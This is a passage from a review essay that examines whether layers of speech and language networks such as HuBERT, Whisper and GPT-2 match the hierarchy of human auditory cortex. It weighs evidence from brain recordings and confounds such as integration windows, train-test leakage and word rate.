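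*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* extended the comparison to 19 networks, nine released by other groups and ten trained by the team. The team used the recordings from the 2018 study and a second set. Fifteen of the networks predicted the recordings better than the fixed filters did. To compare networks of different depths, the team gave each layer a position from 0 (first) to 1 (last), then found which position typically best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex and in each of three regions in front of, beside and behind it.

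For nearly all 15 networks, the three surrounding regions matched later layers than the primary cortex. This held in both sets of recordings and with both regression and RSA, and it disappeared when the team shuffled the networks' weights. It is the broadest evidence for a shared order, but that order has only two steps, because the three surrounding regions did not differ reliably from one another. The earliest and deepest layers also had little match in the cortex, since even the primary cortex corresponded to middle layers and the deepest layers were almost never the best match for any voxel.

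Regression and RSA gave similar results for which networks were most like the brain ($R^2$ of 0.75 in one set of recordings and 0.79 in the other), but much less similar results for which layer best matched each region (0.21 in both). Noise is unlikely to explain this difference, because each method matched regions to nearly the same layers in both sets of recordings (0.87 for regression and 0.94 for RSA). The layer matched to a region therefore depends partly on the method.

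The test also provides little evidence about the sequence from sound to phoneme to word. The recordings included responses to speech, music and other everyday sounds, and the team averaged each network's activations over each whole sound. A region could match a deeper layer simply because both distinguish speech from music.

### Speech from the auditory nerve to the superior temporal gyrus

Li and colleagues used only speech. Nine patients listened to 599 English sentences while 553 electrodes recorded from the auditory cortex, 81 on Heschl's gyrus and 472 on the superior temporal gyrus. The team simulated neurons in the auditory nerve and midbrain with a biophysical model. They predicted the responses at each site from five speech networks, one layer at a time, and divided each prediction score by the score of a baseline built from the spectrogram, loudness, pitch and phonetic features.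 The table gives the results for HuBERT.

| Region | Sites analysed | Best transformer layer | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve | 50 simulated neurons | 1 | 39.9% |
| Midbrain | 100 simulated neurons | 1 | 76.3% |
| Heschl's gyrus | 53 electrodes | 1, with all layers about equal | 3.4%, not significant |
| Superior temporal gyrus | 144 electrodes | 10 | 23.0% |

Only the last row shows a clear best-matching layer for real brain activity. The rows appear to progress from layer 1 to layer 10, and networks with a similar architecture but different training showed the same general trend, but the first two rows compare HuBERT with another computer model. In Heschl's gyrus, every transformer layer did about equally well and none reliably beat the baseline. The evidence for a shared order within the cortex is therefore a contrast between one region with no clear best layer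 and another that late layers match best.

Results also varied within the superior temporal gyrus. Li and colleagues divided its electrodes into two groups by the shape of their responses. Electrodes that stayed active through a sentence matched layer 10 best, although layers 6 to 12 did not differ significantly. Electrodes that responded mainly when a sentence began matched layer 5 best, but only the first transformer layer was significantly worse. They suggest that HuBERT keeps information about sentence onsets throughout its layers, so a deep layer can match a brain response that involves no deep processing.

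The same study also provides evidence about layer order that doesn't depend on brain recordings. Li and colleagues predicted HuBERT's activations from acoustic and phonetic descriptions of the sentences and calculated how much variance only one description could explain. At the output of the convolution layers, the spectrogram's unique share was 20.0% and that of phonetic features was 1.7%. By transformer layer 4, phonetic features were slightly ahead, at 3.5% against 2.7%, and they peaked at layer 11, at 4.0% against 2.9%. HuBERT therefore moves from acoustic towards phonetic information, but mostly because the acoustic share falls steeply, while the phonetic share rises only a little. Layers with a larger phonetic share also better predicted responses in the superior temporal gyrus ($r = 0.77$), but not in the other three regions.

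The use of context followed a similar pattern. A transformer layer computes the activation for each moment by weighting other moments in the recording differently. In HuBERT's deeper layers, these weights increasingly favored the preceding phonemes and syllables. Layers with a stronger preference for them predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus better, while for the earlier regions the relationship was mostly negative.

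Li and colleagues trained one copy of HuBERT on English and another on Mandarin to test whether the match went beyond general properties of sound. English speakers and three Mandarin speakers then heard both languages, and each group understood only its own. For the English network and English listeners, the normalised score was higher for English speech than for Mandarin speech, by 0.160 at the output of the convolution layers and by 0.314 at layer 10. For the Mandarin network and Mandarin listeners, the advantage of Mandarin speech rose from 0.293 to 0.405 at layer 9. A model that used only the spectrogram predicted responses to both languages about equally well.

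This is some of the best evidence that the match between deep layers and the superior temporal gyrus goes beyond acoustics, because a purely acoustic match should not depend on which language the network and the listener know. But in both pairings the network and the listener shared a language, so a lower score for foreign speech could come from the network's lack of exposure to it, the listener's, or both.

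### A recogniser that processes speech in order

A best-layer map shows that a layer and a region have something in common, but not what it is. Keshishian, Mischler and colleagues (2025) tried to identify it in *Parallel hierarchical encoding of linguistic representations in the human auditory cortex*, a study since published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Fifteen patients listened to 30 minutes of stories. The team analysed 291 sites that responded to speech in the auditory cortex and the inferior frontal gyrus, a part of the frontal lobe involved in language.

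The network turns a spectrogram into letters. Six recurrent layers process the sound in order, so their activations never depend on later speech, but HuBERT and Whisper's encoder use the sound both before and after each moment. A separate layer, the prediction branch, receives the letters produced so far and acts as a small language model.

The team assigned each site to the layer that predicted it best. Sites farther from the primary auditory cortex tended to match deeper layers (a rank correlation of 0.61), as did sites that responded later (0.37). The inner end of Heschl's gyrus matched early layers. The matching layers were progressively deeper for the middle of the superior temporal gyrus, then its rear and front parts, then the inferior frontal gyrus.

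They then tested what the sites and the network's units represent:

1. They predicted the activity of a site from a list of properties of the speech, including pitch, phonemes, the probability of sound sequences, word frequency and a measure related to word meaning.
2. They replaced one property with a control version and measured how much the prediction worsened, repeating this 100 times.
3. They counted the property as encoded if the loss was statistically significant.
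4. They did the same for individual units in the network.

Properties of words were more widespread outside the primary auditory cortex than inside it, and in deeper network layers than in early ones. The different properties also emerged in a similar order over time in the brain and the network. This comparison addresses the claim about layer order much more directly than a prediction score does, because it identifies linguistic levels in both systems.

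Fadelli's *Human brain and AI speech recognition decode speech in similar step-by-step stages* (2026) quotes the senior author, Nima Mesgarani, as calling the two sequences nearly identical. The reported correlations are weaker than that description implies. With a rank correlation of 0.61, distance accounts for about 38% of the variation in layer rank, and response time accounts for about 14%. The maps of linguistic properties scale each property to its own maximum, so they show where a property is most common but not whether it is common anywhere. "Semantic" is also narrower than it might seem, because one of the measures is semantic neighbourhood density, roughly the number of words with similar meanings.

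The same caution applies to the top of the network's hierarchy. The inferior frontal gyrus matched the last layers and especially the prediction branch, which Keshishian and colleagues place after the sixth layer. But this branch runs alongside the six layers and takes letters as input. A match with it suggests that the frontal site uses linguistic context, not that the site is a seventh stage in processing sound. Deeper layers also matched mostly sites in the left hemisphere, but the network has no counterpart to the brain's division into hemispheres.

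Keshishian and colleagues also tested the effect of language, using versions of the recogniser that use context in both directions. A version trained on French represented the pitch of English speech as well as the English version did, but it represented only some of the linguistic properties strongly. Activations in the two versions were similar in the first three layers and then diverged. Like the English and Mandarin results, this indicates that what a network learns about a particular language is mostly in its deeper layers.

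### Deeper layers and later responses

If the brain and a network carry out similar steps in a similar order, deeper layers should match later brain activity. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, using MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They gave language models the text of the books. For nine layers of each model, they found how long after the start of a word the layer best matched the MEG signal, then correlated that delay with the layer's depth.

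| Text model | Correlation between depth and time |
|---|---|
| Average of nine recent and older models | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 XL, the oldest of the nine | 0.85 |
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.44, not significant |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, no context | 0.19, not significant |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 1,000 words of context | 0.93 |

The striking average of 0.99 comes from nine points that the team had already averaged over nine models, which removes much of the scatter. More importantly for speech, these models never have to turn sound into phonemes or phonemes into words, so the order of their layers can correspond only to what the brain does with words once it has begun to recognise them.

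Raugel and colleagues included one speech network, wav2vec 2.0. Overall, it matched the MEG signal about as well as the text models did, but its layers followed the brain's timing much less closely. The same was true of the text models BERT and RoBERTa, which also use context from both directions. This suggests that access to later input disrupts the match in timing, though three networks are too few to be sure. HuBERT and Whisper's encoder also use later input, so the order found in other text models is not a reason to expect the same order in these two networks.

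Ciferri and colleagues report that Whisper-base's early layers best predicted ECoG activity before and around the start of a word, while its middle layers best predicted activity afterwards. Over the same period, the best-predicted sites shifted from the rear of the auditory cortex towards the front of the superior temporal gyrus and the frontal lobe. They link these shifts to a change from acoustic to phonetic processing, but did not isolate any linguistic level.

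The pre-word activity is also hard to interpret. The encoding model received sound starting 200 milliseconds before each word, but predicted brain activity starting two seconds before it. In continuous speech, activity in those two seconds includes responses to several earlier words. A match between an early layer and activity before "day" could therefore reflect anticipation of "day", or a response to the preceding words that happens to be predictable from "day".

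An earlier MEG study, *On the similarities of representations in artificial and brain neural networks*, found what it calls a quasi-hierarchical organisation in the auditory cortex, which qualitatively matched the hidden layers of a speech recogniser. When the researchers reorganised those layers to follow patterns of brain activity, word recognition improved substantially. This is a practical reason to take the brain's organisation seriously, but it also implies that the original layers did not fully match it.

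### Networks that do not fit

In *Training neural networks to recognize speech increased their correspondence to the human auditory pathway*, Thompson, Bengio and colleagues (2021) found that training improved the overall match with the brain but did not produce a shared hierarchy of acoustic features. This can happen if every layer becomes better at predicting every brain region, which raises the overall match without making the order of the layers any clearer. Kell and colleagues got a different result, which is a good reason to report overall match and layer order separately.

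A network can perform its task well and still match the auditory cortex poorly. Four of the 19 networks in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* predicted the cortex no better than the fixed filters, and some did substantially worse. The poor predictors included recent systems for transcribing speech and for describing sounds in words, as Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2022) reported in *Many, but not all, deep neural network audio models predict auditory cortex*. The published comparison of layers with regions summarises only the 15 networks that beat the filters. Its conclusion therefore applies to networks that already resemble the auditory cortex, and we cannot assume that a new speech network does.

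Training conditions explain part of the variation. The team's own networks predicted brain responses significantly less well when retrained on clean speech than when trained with background noise. Networks trained to recognise words or speakers were generally best at predicting responses specific to speech, while those trained to classify a wide range of sounds were better for music and pitch. These results make sense because people have to understand speech in noisy places and recognise many other sounds. A mismatch between a network and the cortex may therefore result from how the network was trained, even if its layers have been described correctly.

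*Signatures of the Auditory Cortex Reveal Discrepancies Across Speech Recognition Models* ran simulated versions of fMRI experiments on speech networks to test whether they would reproduce characteristic response patterns of the human auditory cortex. Networks trained to identify phonemes or other units smaller than words reproduced them best, while networks trained on whole words and self-supervised networks did worse.

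This seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, in which self-supervised HuBERT had the highest average score everywhere except Heschl's gyrus. Both findings could be right, because a regression can give little or no weight to the parts of HuBERT that are unlike the brain, whereas a simulated experiment may be more sensitive to how the whole network responds. If so, HuBERT contains brain-like information but is not organised much like the auditory cortex.

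The semantic end of the supposed order has the least support. In *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2024) removed simple properties of the stimulus from network activations before predicting fMRI recordings. Text models still predicted the later language regions, but speech networks predicted only the early auditory regions. This suggests that the late layers of a speech network match language regions mainly because they encode properties of the sound that correlate with meaning. The recogniser that Keshishian and colleagues studied may be a partial exception, since its prediction branch learns from sequences of letters, but most networks in this field have no such branch.

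### Whether the cortex processes speech in series

Each layer of a network receives its input from the layer before it. The layers match the cortex in this way only if the superior temporal gyrus similarly depends on Heschl's gyrus for its input. *Parallel and distributed encoding of speech across human auditory cortex* (Hamilton, Oganian and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it does, using recordings from 636 sites in nine patients, along with electrical stimulation and a surgical case.

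The first test was timing. In a serial system, the superior temporal gyrus should respond after the primary cortex. Most of it did, but a small zone at the rear responded to the start of a sentence as quickly as the inner end of Heschl's gyrus, and activity in the two places rose and fell together with no measurable delay. The zone mostly signalled that sound had begun and had few of the sharply tuned responses to single frequencies that are typical of Heschl's gyrus, so it was not a second primary cortex.

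Electrical stimulation in seven patients showed a sharper difference between the two regions. Stimulating 20 sites on the upper surface of the temporal lobe, including Heschl's gyrus, made patients hear sounds such as buzzing or running water. They could still hear and repeat spoken words during stimulation at every site. Stimulating the superior temporal gyrus produced no sounds but made words hard to understand. One patient said that syllables seemed to swap places.

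Surgeons destroyed most of a 33-year-old man's left Heschl's gyrus to stop his seizures, but he could still hear and understand speech normally. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the primary auditory cortex is not the main source of input to the whole superior temporal gyrus. They propose that this gyrus also receives auditory signals directly from the thalamus, which relays sensory information to the cortex.

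The surgical case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the man still had his right Heschl's gyrus, which may have supplied what the left side had lost. Stimulation also disturbs only a small area and may leave enough of Heschl's gyrus working to pass speech on. But neither objection explains the fast responses, which a simple chain from one region to the next would also have to explain. The team acknowledges that its proposed route from the thalamus is more speculative.

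Parallel input would also help explain two results from Li and colleagues. Heschl's gyrus had no preferred layer in HuBERT, and the sites in the superior temporal gyrus that responded to sentence onsets had only a slight preference. These results are puzzling if speech passes through the regions in the order of HuBERT's layers, but less so if the regions extract different information from the sound at the same time.

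Hamilton and colleagues did find some order in the auditory cortex. Responses to pure tones became weaker from Heschl's gyrus outwards, while responses to speech became stronger. Heschl's gyrus and the area behind it mostly represented the absolute pitch of a voice, and more lateral areas represented changes in pitch and phonetic features. Premise 2 therefore holds for *what* the regions represent, at least in the broad contrast between primary and surrounding cortex. It is doubtful for the order in which the regions process sound, whereas a network's layers process it in a definite order. Processing may also be parallel at higher levels. *Parallel processing in speech perception with local and global representations* argues that the brain keeps several representations that draw on different amounts of context, rather than a single one that is consistent from sentence to sound.

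### Regions or a mosaic

All of these studies assign each recording site to a single level. Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*, questioned this by testing whether separate regions represent phonemes, syllables and words, or whether each small patch of cortex represents all three. The data came from two patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes paralysis, who tried to say about 20,000 sentences. Surgeons had implanted eight arrays in their motor cortex and inferior frontal gyrus, each 3.2 millimetres square with 64 electrodes.

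The results favoured the mosaic. In each array, the team picked the ten electrodes that best represented phonemes, the ten best for syllables and the ten best for words. On average, 9.3 electrodes were in all three groups. If the groups were unrelated, the expected number would be

$$64 \times \left(\frac{10}{64}\right)^3 \approx 0.24$$

Arrays that represented phonemes well also tended to represent words well ($R^2 = 0.58$). The inferior frontal gyrus, where words should be represented under the first hypothesis, represented all three levels less well than the motor cortex did. The levels differed more clearly in timing than in location, since information about a word lasted about a second longer than information about a phoneme.

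Some of this overlap probably comes from where the electrodes sit. An electrode close to active neurons records a cleaner signal and scores better on every measure, so it could make all three lists even if different neurons nearby represented each level. Words also consist of phonemes, which makes the measures hard to separate. The patients were also producing speech, not listening to it. A mosaic in the motor cortex, which has to coordinate all these levels to move the mouth, does not show that there is one in the superior temporal gyrus.

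The auditory cortex shows signs of something intermediate. The review *Speech Neurophysiology in Realistic Contexts* (2025) reports that, in single-neuron recordings, cells beneath one point on the cortical surface tend to share a dominant speech feature, as earlier ECoG work had suggested. But cells at different depths also respond to other features, which a surface electrode would blend into one signal.

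This blending changes what a best-layer map means. A patch 3.2 millimetres across is about the size of an fMRI voxel or the area under an ECoG electrode. If some neurons in the patch respond to phonemes and others to words, the layer that predicts the patch best will be the one that most usefully combines phoneme and word information. That could easily be a middle layer, even if no neuron in the patch responds to anything between phonemes and words. A gradual change from early to late layers across the cortex could then reflect changing proportions of the two kinds of neurons rather than a succession of processing stages.

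## Other explanations for the match between layers and regions

A match between late layers and the superior temporal gyrus supports a claim about features only if the match is unlikely to have another cause (premise 4 of the argument from agreement to validation). Other possible causes are the network's architecture, the length of sound each layer responds to, simple properties of speech, mistakes in the analysis, and the size of the activations.

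Some of these could explain why a network predicts the brain well without explaining why its layers follow the cortical order. The order depends on a difference between differences. Write $s$ for a prediction score, STG for the superior temporal gyrus and HG for Heschl's gyrus:

$$D = \big[s(\text{late},\text{STG}) - s(\text{early},\text{STG})\big] - \big[s(\text{late},\text{HG}) - s(\text{early},\text{HG})\big]$$

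A shared order requires $D$ to be positive, meaning that moving to a later layer raises the score more in the superior temporal gyrus than in Heschl's gyrus. $D$ stays the same if a confound adds 0.05 to all four scores or helps late layers equally in both regions. An alternative can explain the order only if it changes the benefit of later layers by different amounts in the two regions.

### Networks with random weights

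An untrained network has random weights, so any match with the brain must come from its architecture and the sound itself. In *Inductive biases, pretraining and fine-tuning jointly account for brain responses to speech*, Millet and King (2021) tested this with fMRI recordings of 102 Dutch speakers, each of whom heard 60 unrelated sentences. They built 30 networks, each with three convolutional layers, a bidirectional recurrent layer and an output layer. They left six with random weights and trained the other 24 to transcribe Dutch, English or Bengali, or to classify everyday sounds.

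Millet and King started with an encoding model based on a mel filterbank, which is similar to a spectrogram, and then added the layers in order. The gain from layer $L$ was

$$\Delta R_L = R(X_{0,\dots,L}) - R(X_{0,\dots,L-1})$$

where $R$ is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity and layer 0 is the filterbank. In the random networks, the first layers improved predictions around the primary and secondary auditory cortex and in the superior temporal gyrus. The deepest layers improved them in a scattered set of other areas. Millet and King conclude that the layers of a random network map onto the auditory hierarchy automatically.

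If an untrained network can produce the same match, a claim about layer order can't rest on the match alone, because random weights contain no learned features for phonemes or words. But the method behind this result favours it to some extent. When two layers contain the same information, the method attributes the shared predictive power to the earlier layer, because that layer enters the model first. Late layers could predict the auditory cortex just as well and still show no gain there. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* compared the layers separately and found that shuffling the trained weights removed the match between layers and regions. The two studies also used different sounds and networks, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

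Training on Dutch improved the predictions of every layer except the first. Networks trained on English did about as well as those trained on Dutch, while those trained on Bengali did significantly worse. Millet and King attribute this to the sounds of the languages, since Dutch is closer to English than to Bengali. But the networks all transcribed poorly, with word error rates of 59% for Dutch, 78% for English and 85% for Bengali, so the Bengali networks may also have learned less.

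The training data that worked best depended on the brain region. Networks trained on everyday sounds predicted the primary and secondary auditory cortex better than those trained on Dutch or English, even though they had only 10 hours of audio instead of 66. Networks trained on Dutch did better in the temporoparietal junction, a later region involved in speech. All the networks had the same architecture, so architecture can't explain this difference.

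*Human EEG and Recurrent Neural Networks Exhibit Common Temporal Dynamics* also found that some of the match exists before training. Untrained versions of the speech recogniser Deep Speech already pass on a rhythm of about seven cycles per second that is related to stressed syllables. In the trained network, the recurrent layer resembled the EEG most closely. The study suggests that training might link this rhythm to fluctuations at other frequencies.

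For text models, *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) used a different kind of control. It used fMRI recordings of six people reading 243 sentences to compare ordinary language models with three models that have a similar architecture and training task but learned from protein sequences. The protein models scored at most 0.03, while the weakest text model scored 0.23, so this architecture and training task are not enough to produce the match. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the protein models, because their vocabularies consist mainly of amino acids and they may have received the English sentences in garbled form. A random speech network avoids this problem because it receives the same sound as a trained one.

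Analysis choices can also make random networks appear to match the brain better than they do. Some vision studies have reported that untrained networks match the primary visual cortex (V1) better than trained ones. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) traced one of their own earlier results of this kind to a choice about normalisation. The untrained network's advantage appeared in RSA when the analysis left in a pattern of voxel responses common to all the images. Removing that pattern reduced the advantage from 0.030 to 0.005 in one dataset. With ridge regression, the trained network matched V1 better than the untrained one in both datasets, although a simple description of brightness and contrast matched it better than any network.

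### Longer time windows

The integration window of a neuron or network unit is the stretch of sound that can affect its response. Norman-Haignere, Long and colleagues (2020) recorded from inside the skulls of epilepsy patients and showed that these windows become about three times longer along the auditory hierarchy (*Multiscale integration organizes hierarchical computation in human auditory cortex*). Li and colleagues' estimates for Heschl's gyrus and the superior temporal gyrus follow the same trend. In ferrets, *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information* reports windows of roughly 15 to 150 milliseconds, which are two to three times longer outside the primary auditory cortex than inside it. Ferrets have no language, so the brain does not need words or phonemes to produce this order.

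Windows also grow with depth in many networks, because each convolutional layer combines several neighbouring outputs of the layer below and so draws on a longer stretch of sound. The filter sizes that Millet and King report imply windows of about 120 milliseconds in the first layer, 320 in the second and 520 in the third. The recurrent layer can draw on the whole recording. These windows are the same for random and trained weights, so a random network could match the cortical order partly because of its windows.

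Suppose one brain region follows the average loudness of the last 100 milliseconds and another follows the average of the last 300. An early layer with short windows would predict the first region better, and a later layer with long windows would predict the second better. $D$ would then be positive even if neither the network nor the brain represented phonemes.

Shimizu and colleagues used spectrograms covering 50 to 500 milliseconds of sound to predict brain activity, then measured how much of the variance explained by the spectrograms Whisper's layers also explained. In Heschl's gyrus, this shared variance fell from early to late layers, even with the longest spectrogram. In the superior temporal gyrus, it rose until about layer 16 of 32 and then levelled off. Whisper therefore shows the expected contrast between the two regions within the part of the brain response that a plain spectrogram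 can predict.

Shimizu and colleagues also predicted the spectrogram from Whisper's activations. Early layers represented the most recent sound precisely, while later layers represented a longer stretch less precisely. WavLM showed a similar trend, but HuBERT did not. Before the first transformer layer, HuBERT's activations already covered 100 to 500 milliseconds of sound, and its acoustic information mostly just degraded after that. They attribute the difference to how each network adds information about position. HuBERT uses a convolution, which mixes neighbouring moments, whereas Whisper adds a fixed signal to each moment separately.

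HuBERT is the best counterexample to the idea that layers match brain regions because their time windows widen with depth. Li and colleagues found that its late layers matched the superior temporal gyrus best, but Shimizu and colleagues found that its acoustic windows barely widen with depth. The counterexample is not decisive, because the two teams used different sizes of HuBERT and Shimizu and colleagues looked only at the activation for the latest moment of sound. HuBERT's deeper layers also draw more on preceding phonemes and syllables.

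Changing the speed of speech can show whether two systems with windows of similar length work in the same way. A window tied to time covers the same duration, say 200 milliseconds, whether speech is fast or slow, while one tied to structure lengthens when the words do. *Temporal integration in human auditory cortex is predominantly yoked to absolute time*, a study by Norman-Haignere's group in *Nature Neuroscience*, found that windows in the auditory cortex were only about 5% longer for stretched speech than for compressed speech, even in regions that specialise in speech. In a network trained on speech, by contrast, windows changed from being tied to time in the early layers to being tied to structure in the later ones.

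A late layer and the superior temporal gyrus could have similar integration windows at an ordinary speaking rate and still integrate sound differently. Mapping each region to its best-matching layer at only one speaking rate would miss this difference. If the same layer remained the best match for both fast and slow speech, the similarity would be harder to dismiss as a coincidence in window length.

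### Simple properties of speech

Shimizu and colleagues' six sets of simple features accounted for most of what the speech networks predicted, and their content helps explain why. Two sets described the sound, one gave the probability that someone was speaking, and one listed the phonemes in the last half second. The syntactic set gave each word's part of speech and grammatical role. The semantic set came from GPT-4's answers to 56 yes-or-no questions about each word, given different amounts of preceding context.

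They then calculated how much of the brain activity explained by each set could also be explained by each layer. A value of 0.90 means that the layer explains 90% of what the set explains.

| Feature set | HuBERT | WavLM | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, highest value | 0.90 at layer 0 | 0.80 at layer 0 | 0.79 at layer 5 |
| Spectrogram, lowest value in later layers | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
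| Phonemes, approximate peak in middle to late layers | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The values for syntax and meaning rose more gradually and peaked later than those for phonemes, which is good evidence that the layers are ordered from sound to phonemes to words. Since this order consists of simple properties, it makes little sense to treat them purely as an alternative to it. They do compete with dictionary features as an explanation of the match.

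The variance that the simple features did not explain increased with depth and network size. For the final layer of Whisper, it was largest in the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus. Shimizu and colleagues suggest that it reflects complex, high-level information. It could also reflect acoustic properties that the six feature sets describe poorly, such as pitch, since their spectrogram has only 32 frequency bands.

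Recordings from monkeys show that a network layer can predict brain activity better than a spectrogram does without sharing anything linguistic with the brain. *Deep Neural Networks Explain Spiking Activity in Auditory Cortex* used the layers of speech-recognition networks to predict the activity of individual neurons in squirrel monkeys. Intermediate layers predicted most of the neurons much better than a spectrogram model did, and for some neurons they explained essentially all the variance that any model could. Squirrel monkeys do not understand speech, so these layers must match their neurons through more general properties of sound.

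Some evidence suggests that linguistic information contributes to the human match. Shimizu and colleagues isolated the activity in part of the inferior frontal gyrus that only their semantic features could explain, and found that the speech networks accounted for about 40% of it. The networks did better with more context, up to 5 seconds for HuBERT and WavLM and 30 seconds for Whisper. Low-level acoustic features should benefit less from such long contexts. These results conflict with Oota and colleagues' conclusion that speech networks lack the semantics relevant to the brain, though the networks still left most of the semantic response unexplained.

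*Do self-supervised speech and language models extract similar representations as human brain?* compared wav2vec 2.0 with the text model GPT-2, using ECoG recordings from 16 English speakers who heard 599 sentences. It used canonical correlation analysis to find weighted sums of one network's activations that correlated as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's. The first 50 pairs of sums captured most of what both networks could predict about the brain. Within this shared part, information about context predicted brain activity better than the spectrogram or the fixed meanings of words did.

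GPT-2 received only text, so its overlap with wav2vec 2.0 can't come from acoustic detail given to both networks. But the team repeated each GPT-2 activation for as long as the speaker took to say the word. This gave GPT-2 the exact timing of every word, which wav2vec 2.0 had to extract from the sound. The study kept only each network's best layer at each electrode, so it doesn't test the layer order.

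### Leaks between training and test data

A good score can come from the way researchers split a recording into training and test sets. fMRI responses change slowly, so two successive scans look alike whatever the person hears. If a researcher assigns scans at random, scan 41 may be in the test set while scans 40 and 42 are in the training set. A regression can then predict scan 41 fairly well by giving it a value between those of its neighbours.

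Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a model that uses only this effect. It has one column for each time point in the recording. Apart from a scaling factor, the entry for time $t$ in column $u$ is

$$x_{t,u} = \begin{cases} e^{-(t-u)^2/2\sigma^2} & \text{if } t \text{ and } u \text{ are in the same passage} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

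where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity fades with time. The model contains no words, sounds or meanings. When the researcher holds out whole passages instead, every column for a test passage is zero throughout the training data, so the regression has nothing to learn from and the model scores zero.

The team compared this model with GPT-2 XL on three sets of recordings. With shuffled data, the model's $R^2$ was 103.6 times that of GPT-2 XL for fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because GPT-2 XL barely predicted those recordings. When the team held out whole stories, GPT-2 XL did not reliably beat a constant prediction in any brain region.

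In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues measured how much of GPT-2 XL's score the timing model could account for. They also compared the scores of its 48 layers when the data were shuffled and when continuous stretches were held out.

| Recordings | GPT-2 XL's explained variance that timing accounts for, shuffled data | Correlation between the two layer curves |
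|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading short passages | Over 80% | −0.60 to −0.86 |
| ECoG, reading sentences | Over 50% | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| fMRI, listening to stories | Nearly 100% | −0.65 to 0.46 |

The last column matters most for layer order. For people reading passages, the early and late layers scored best with shuffled data, but the middle layers scored best with held-out passages. The ranges cover three ways of combining the activations for each scan or word, and the curves for the stories were negatively correlated under two of them. A leak can therefore reverse the apparent layer order as well as raise the scores. It seems to distort results less for ECoG, whose signal changes faster.

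In *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025), Nastase agrees with the preprint that the error is real and undermines some influential results. Nastase's main objection is that readers may apply the criticism too widely. Most of the studies Nastase checked had kept continuous stretches of data together, although Nastase calls this a biased selection based on personal familiarity. The preprint's three datasets are also small, with five to ten participants each, and two of them use short, artificial reading tasks.

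In the abstract of their preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, Hadidi and colleagues attributed the interesting connections on these datasets largely to fragile methods and confounds. In the published abstract, they attribute only some apparent alignment to these causes and say that many studies avoid the problem. They also reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found that only one had shuffled the recordings.

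A leak of this kind is unlikely to explain the main speech results, because Millet and King kept blocks of five sentences together and Shimizu and colleagues did not shuffle their data.

### Position and word rate

Some confounds remain even when the data are properly divided. Brain responses can drift over the course of a story or passage, and they change with the number of words a person hears or reads in a given time. Hadidi and colleagues built a model from these two properties alone. In all three datasets, it accounted for more than 98% of the variance that an untrained GPT-2 XL explained, and adding the untrained network to the model did not significantly improve predictions for any voxel, electrode or region.

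Feghhi and colleagues explain how an untrained text network encodes sentence position and length. GPT-2 adds a distinct signal to the input at each position, so sentences at the same place in a passage get similar activations even before training. A nonlinear operation in the first layer shifts the average output above zero, so when researchers add up the activations for all the words in a sentence, the total grows with the number of words.

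For models trained to fill in missing items, Parra used the activation of a single special token instead of a sum, so sentence length may have had little effect on it. This may explain why Parra's protein models scored close to zero even though random networks predict some brain activity. On the same 243 sentences, Feghhi and colleagues found that position and length alone reached an $R^2$ of 0.031, compared with 0.037 for the trained GPT-2 XL. Removing position information from the language models also lowered Parra's correlations by up to 0.4. The comparison with protein models is therefore stronger evidence against architecture as the explanation than against position and length.

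Simple properties also account for most of the variance that the trained GPT-2 XL explains. Position and word rate accounted for over 80% of it for the ECoG recordings and nearly all of it for the stories. Position, word rate and fixed word meanings together accounted for over 85% for the passages. But in the ECoG data, activity at many electrodes rises through a sentence as the reader puts its meaning together. A model of word position could therefore predict activity that reflects understanding, and Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

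Nastase adds that the design of these experiments could produce part of the effect, because the signal rises and falls whenever text appears on the screen. Many studies of natural stories already control for word rate. The explanation for random text networks also does not directly apply to Millet and King's random speech networks, which have no position signal and had to improve on a filterbank. Word rate could still matter in speech, because a unit that responds to syllables also provides a rough count of them.

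### A stricter set of controls

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, argues that establishing alignment takes more than a prediction score, and proposes four requirements. The network's activations must predict new recordings better than both a simple baseline and the best of several deliberately flawed controls. Their pattern of matches across the brain must resemble the pattern found when brains are compared with each other. Removing a proposed mechanism from the activations must selectively worsen the predictions it should affect. Finally, the match must come reasonably close to the agreement between brain recordings.

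None of Jia's 146 final comparisons met these requirements. The comparisons used text models with recordings from three sources, including the Podcast dataset. The controls that most often did best were the model's own activations shifted in time, random numbers with the same dimensions, random numbers with similar autocorrelation, and activations with the layer labels swapped. The success of the swapped labels suggests that the choice of layer made little difference in those comparisons, which is a reason for particular caution about best-layer maps.

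Jia's result is weaker evidence against alignment than the total of 146 failures implies. Only 35 of the 414 prediction tests gave a positive correlation. The activations beat the simple baseline in 196 tests, so in at least 161 of those their own correlation was zero or negative. In most cases, then, there was no match for the controls to explain. Shimizu and colleagues predicted the Podcast recordings from speech networks much more successfully. Jia also compared different Podcast listeners' brains with each other, and they too failed the requirement for a similar pattern of matches, although repeated recordings in another dataset met it. The requirements are sensible, but failing them on the Podcast data does not clearly count against a network.

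### The size of the activations

Random numbers did well in Jia's tests partly because a regression with many varied predictors can fit many different responses. The number of outputs is a poor guide to this variety, since many of them may rise and fall together. A common measure of effective dimensionality is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

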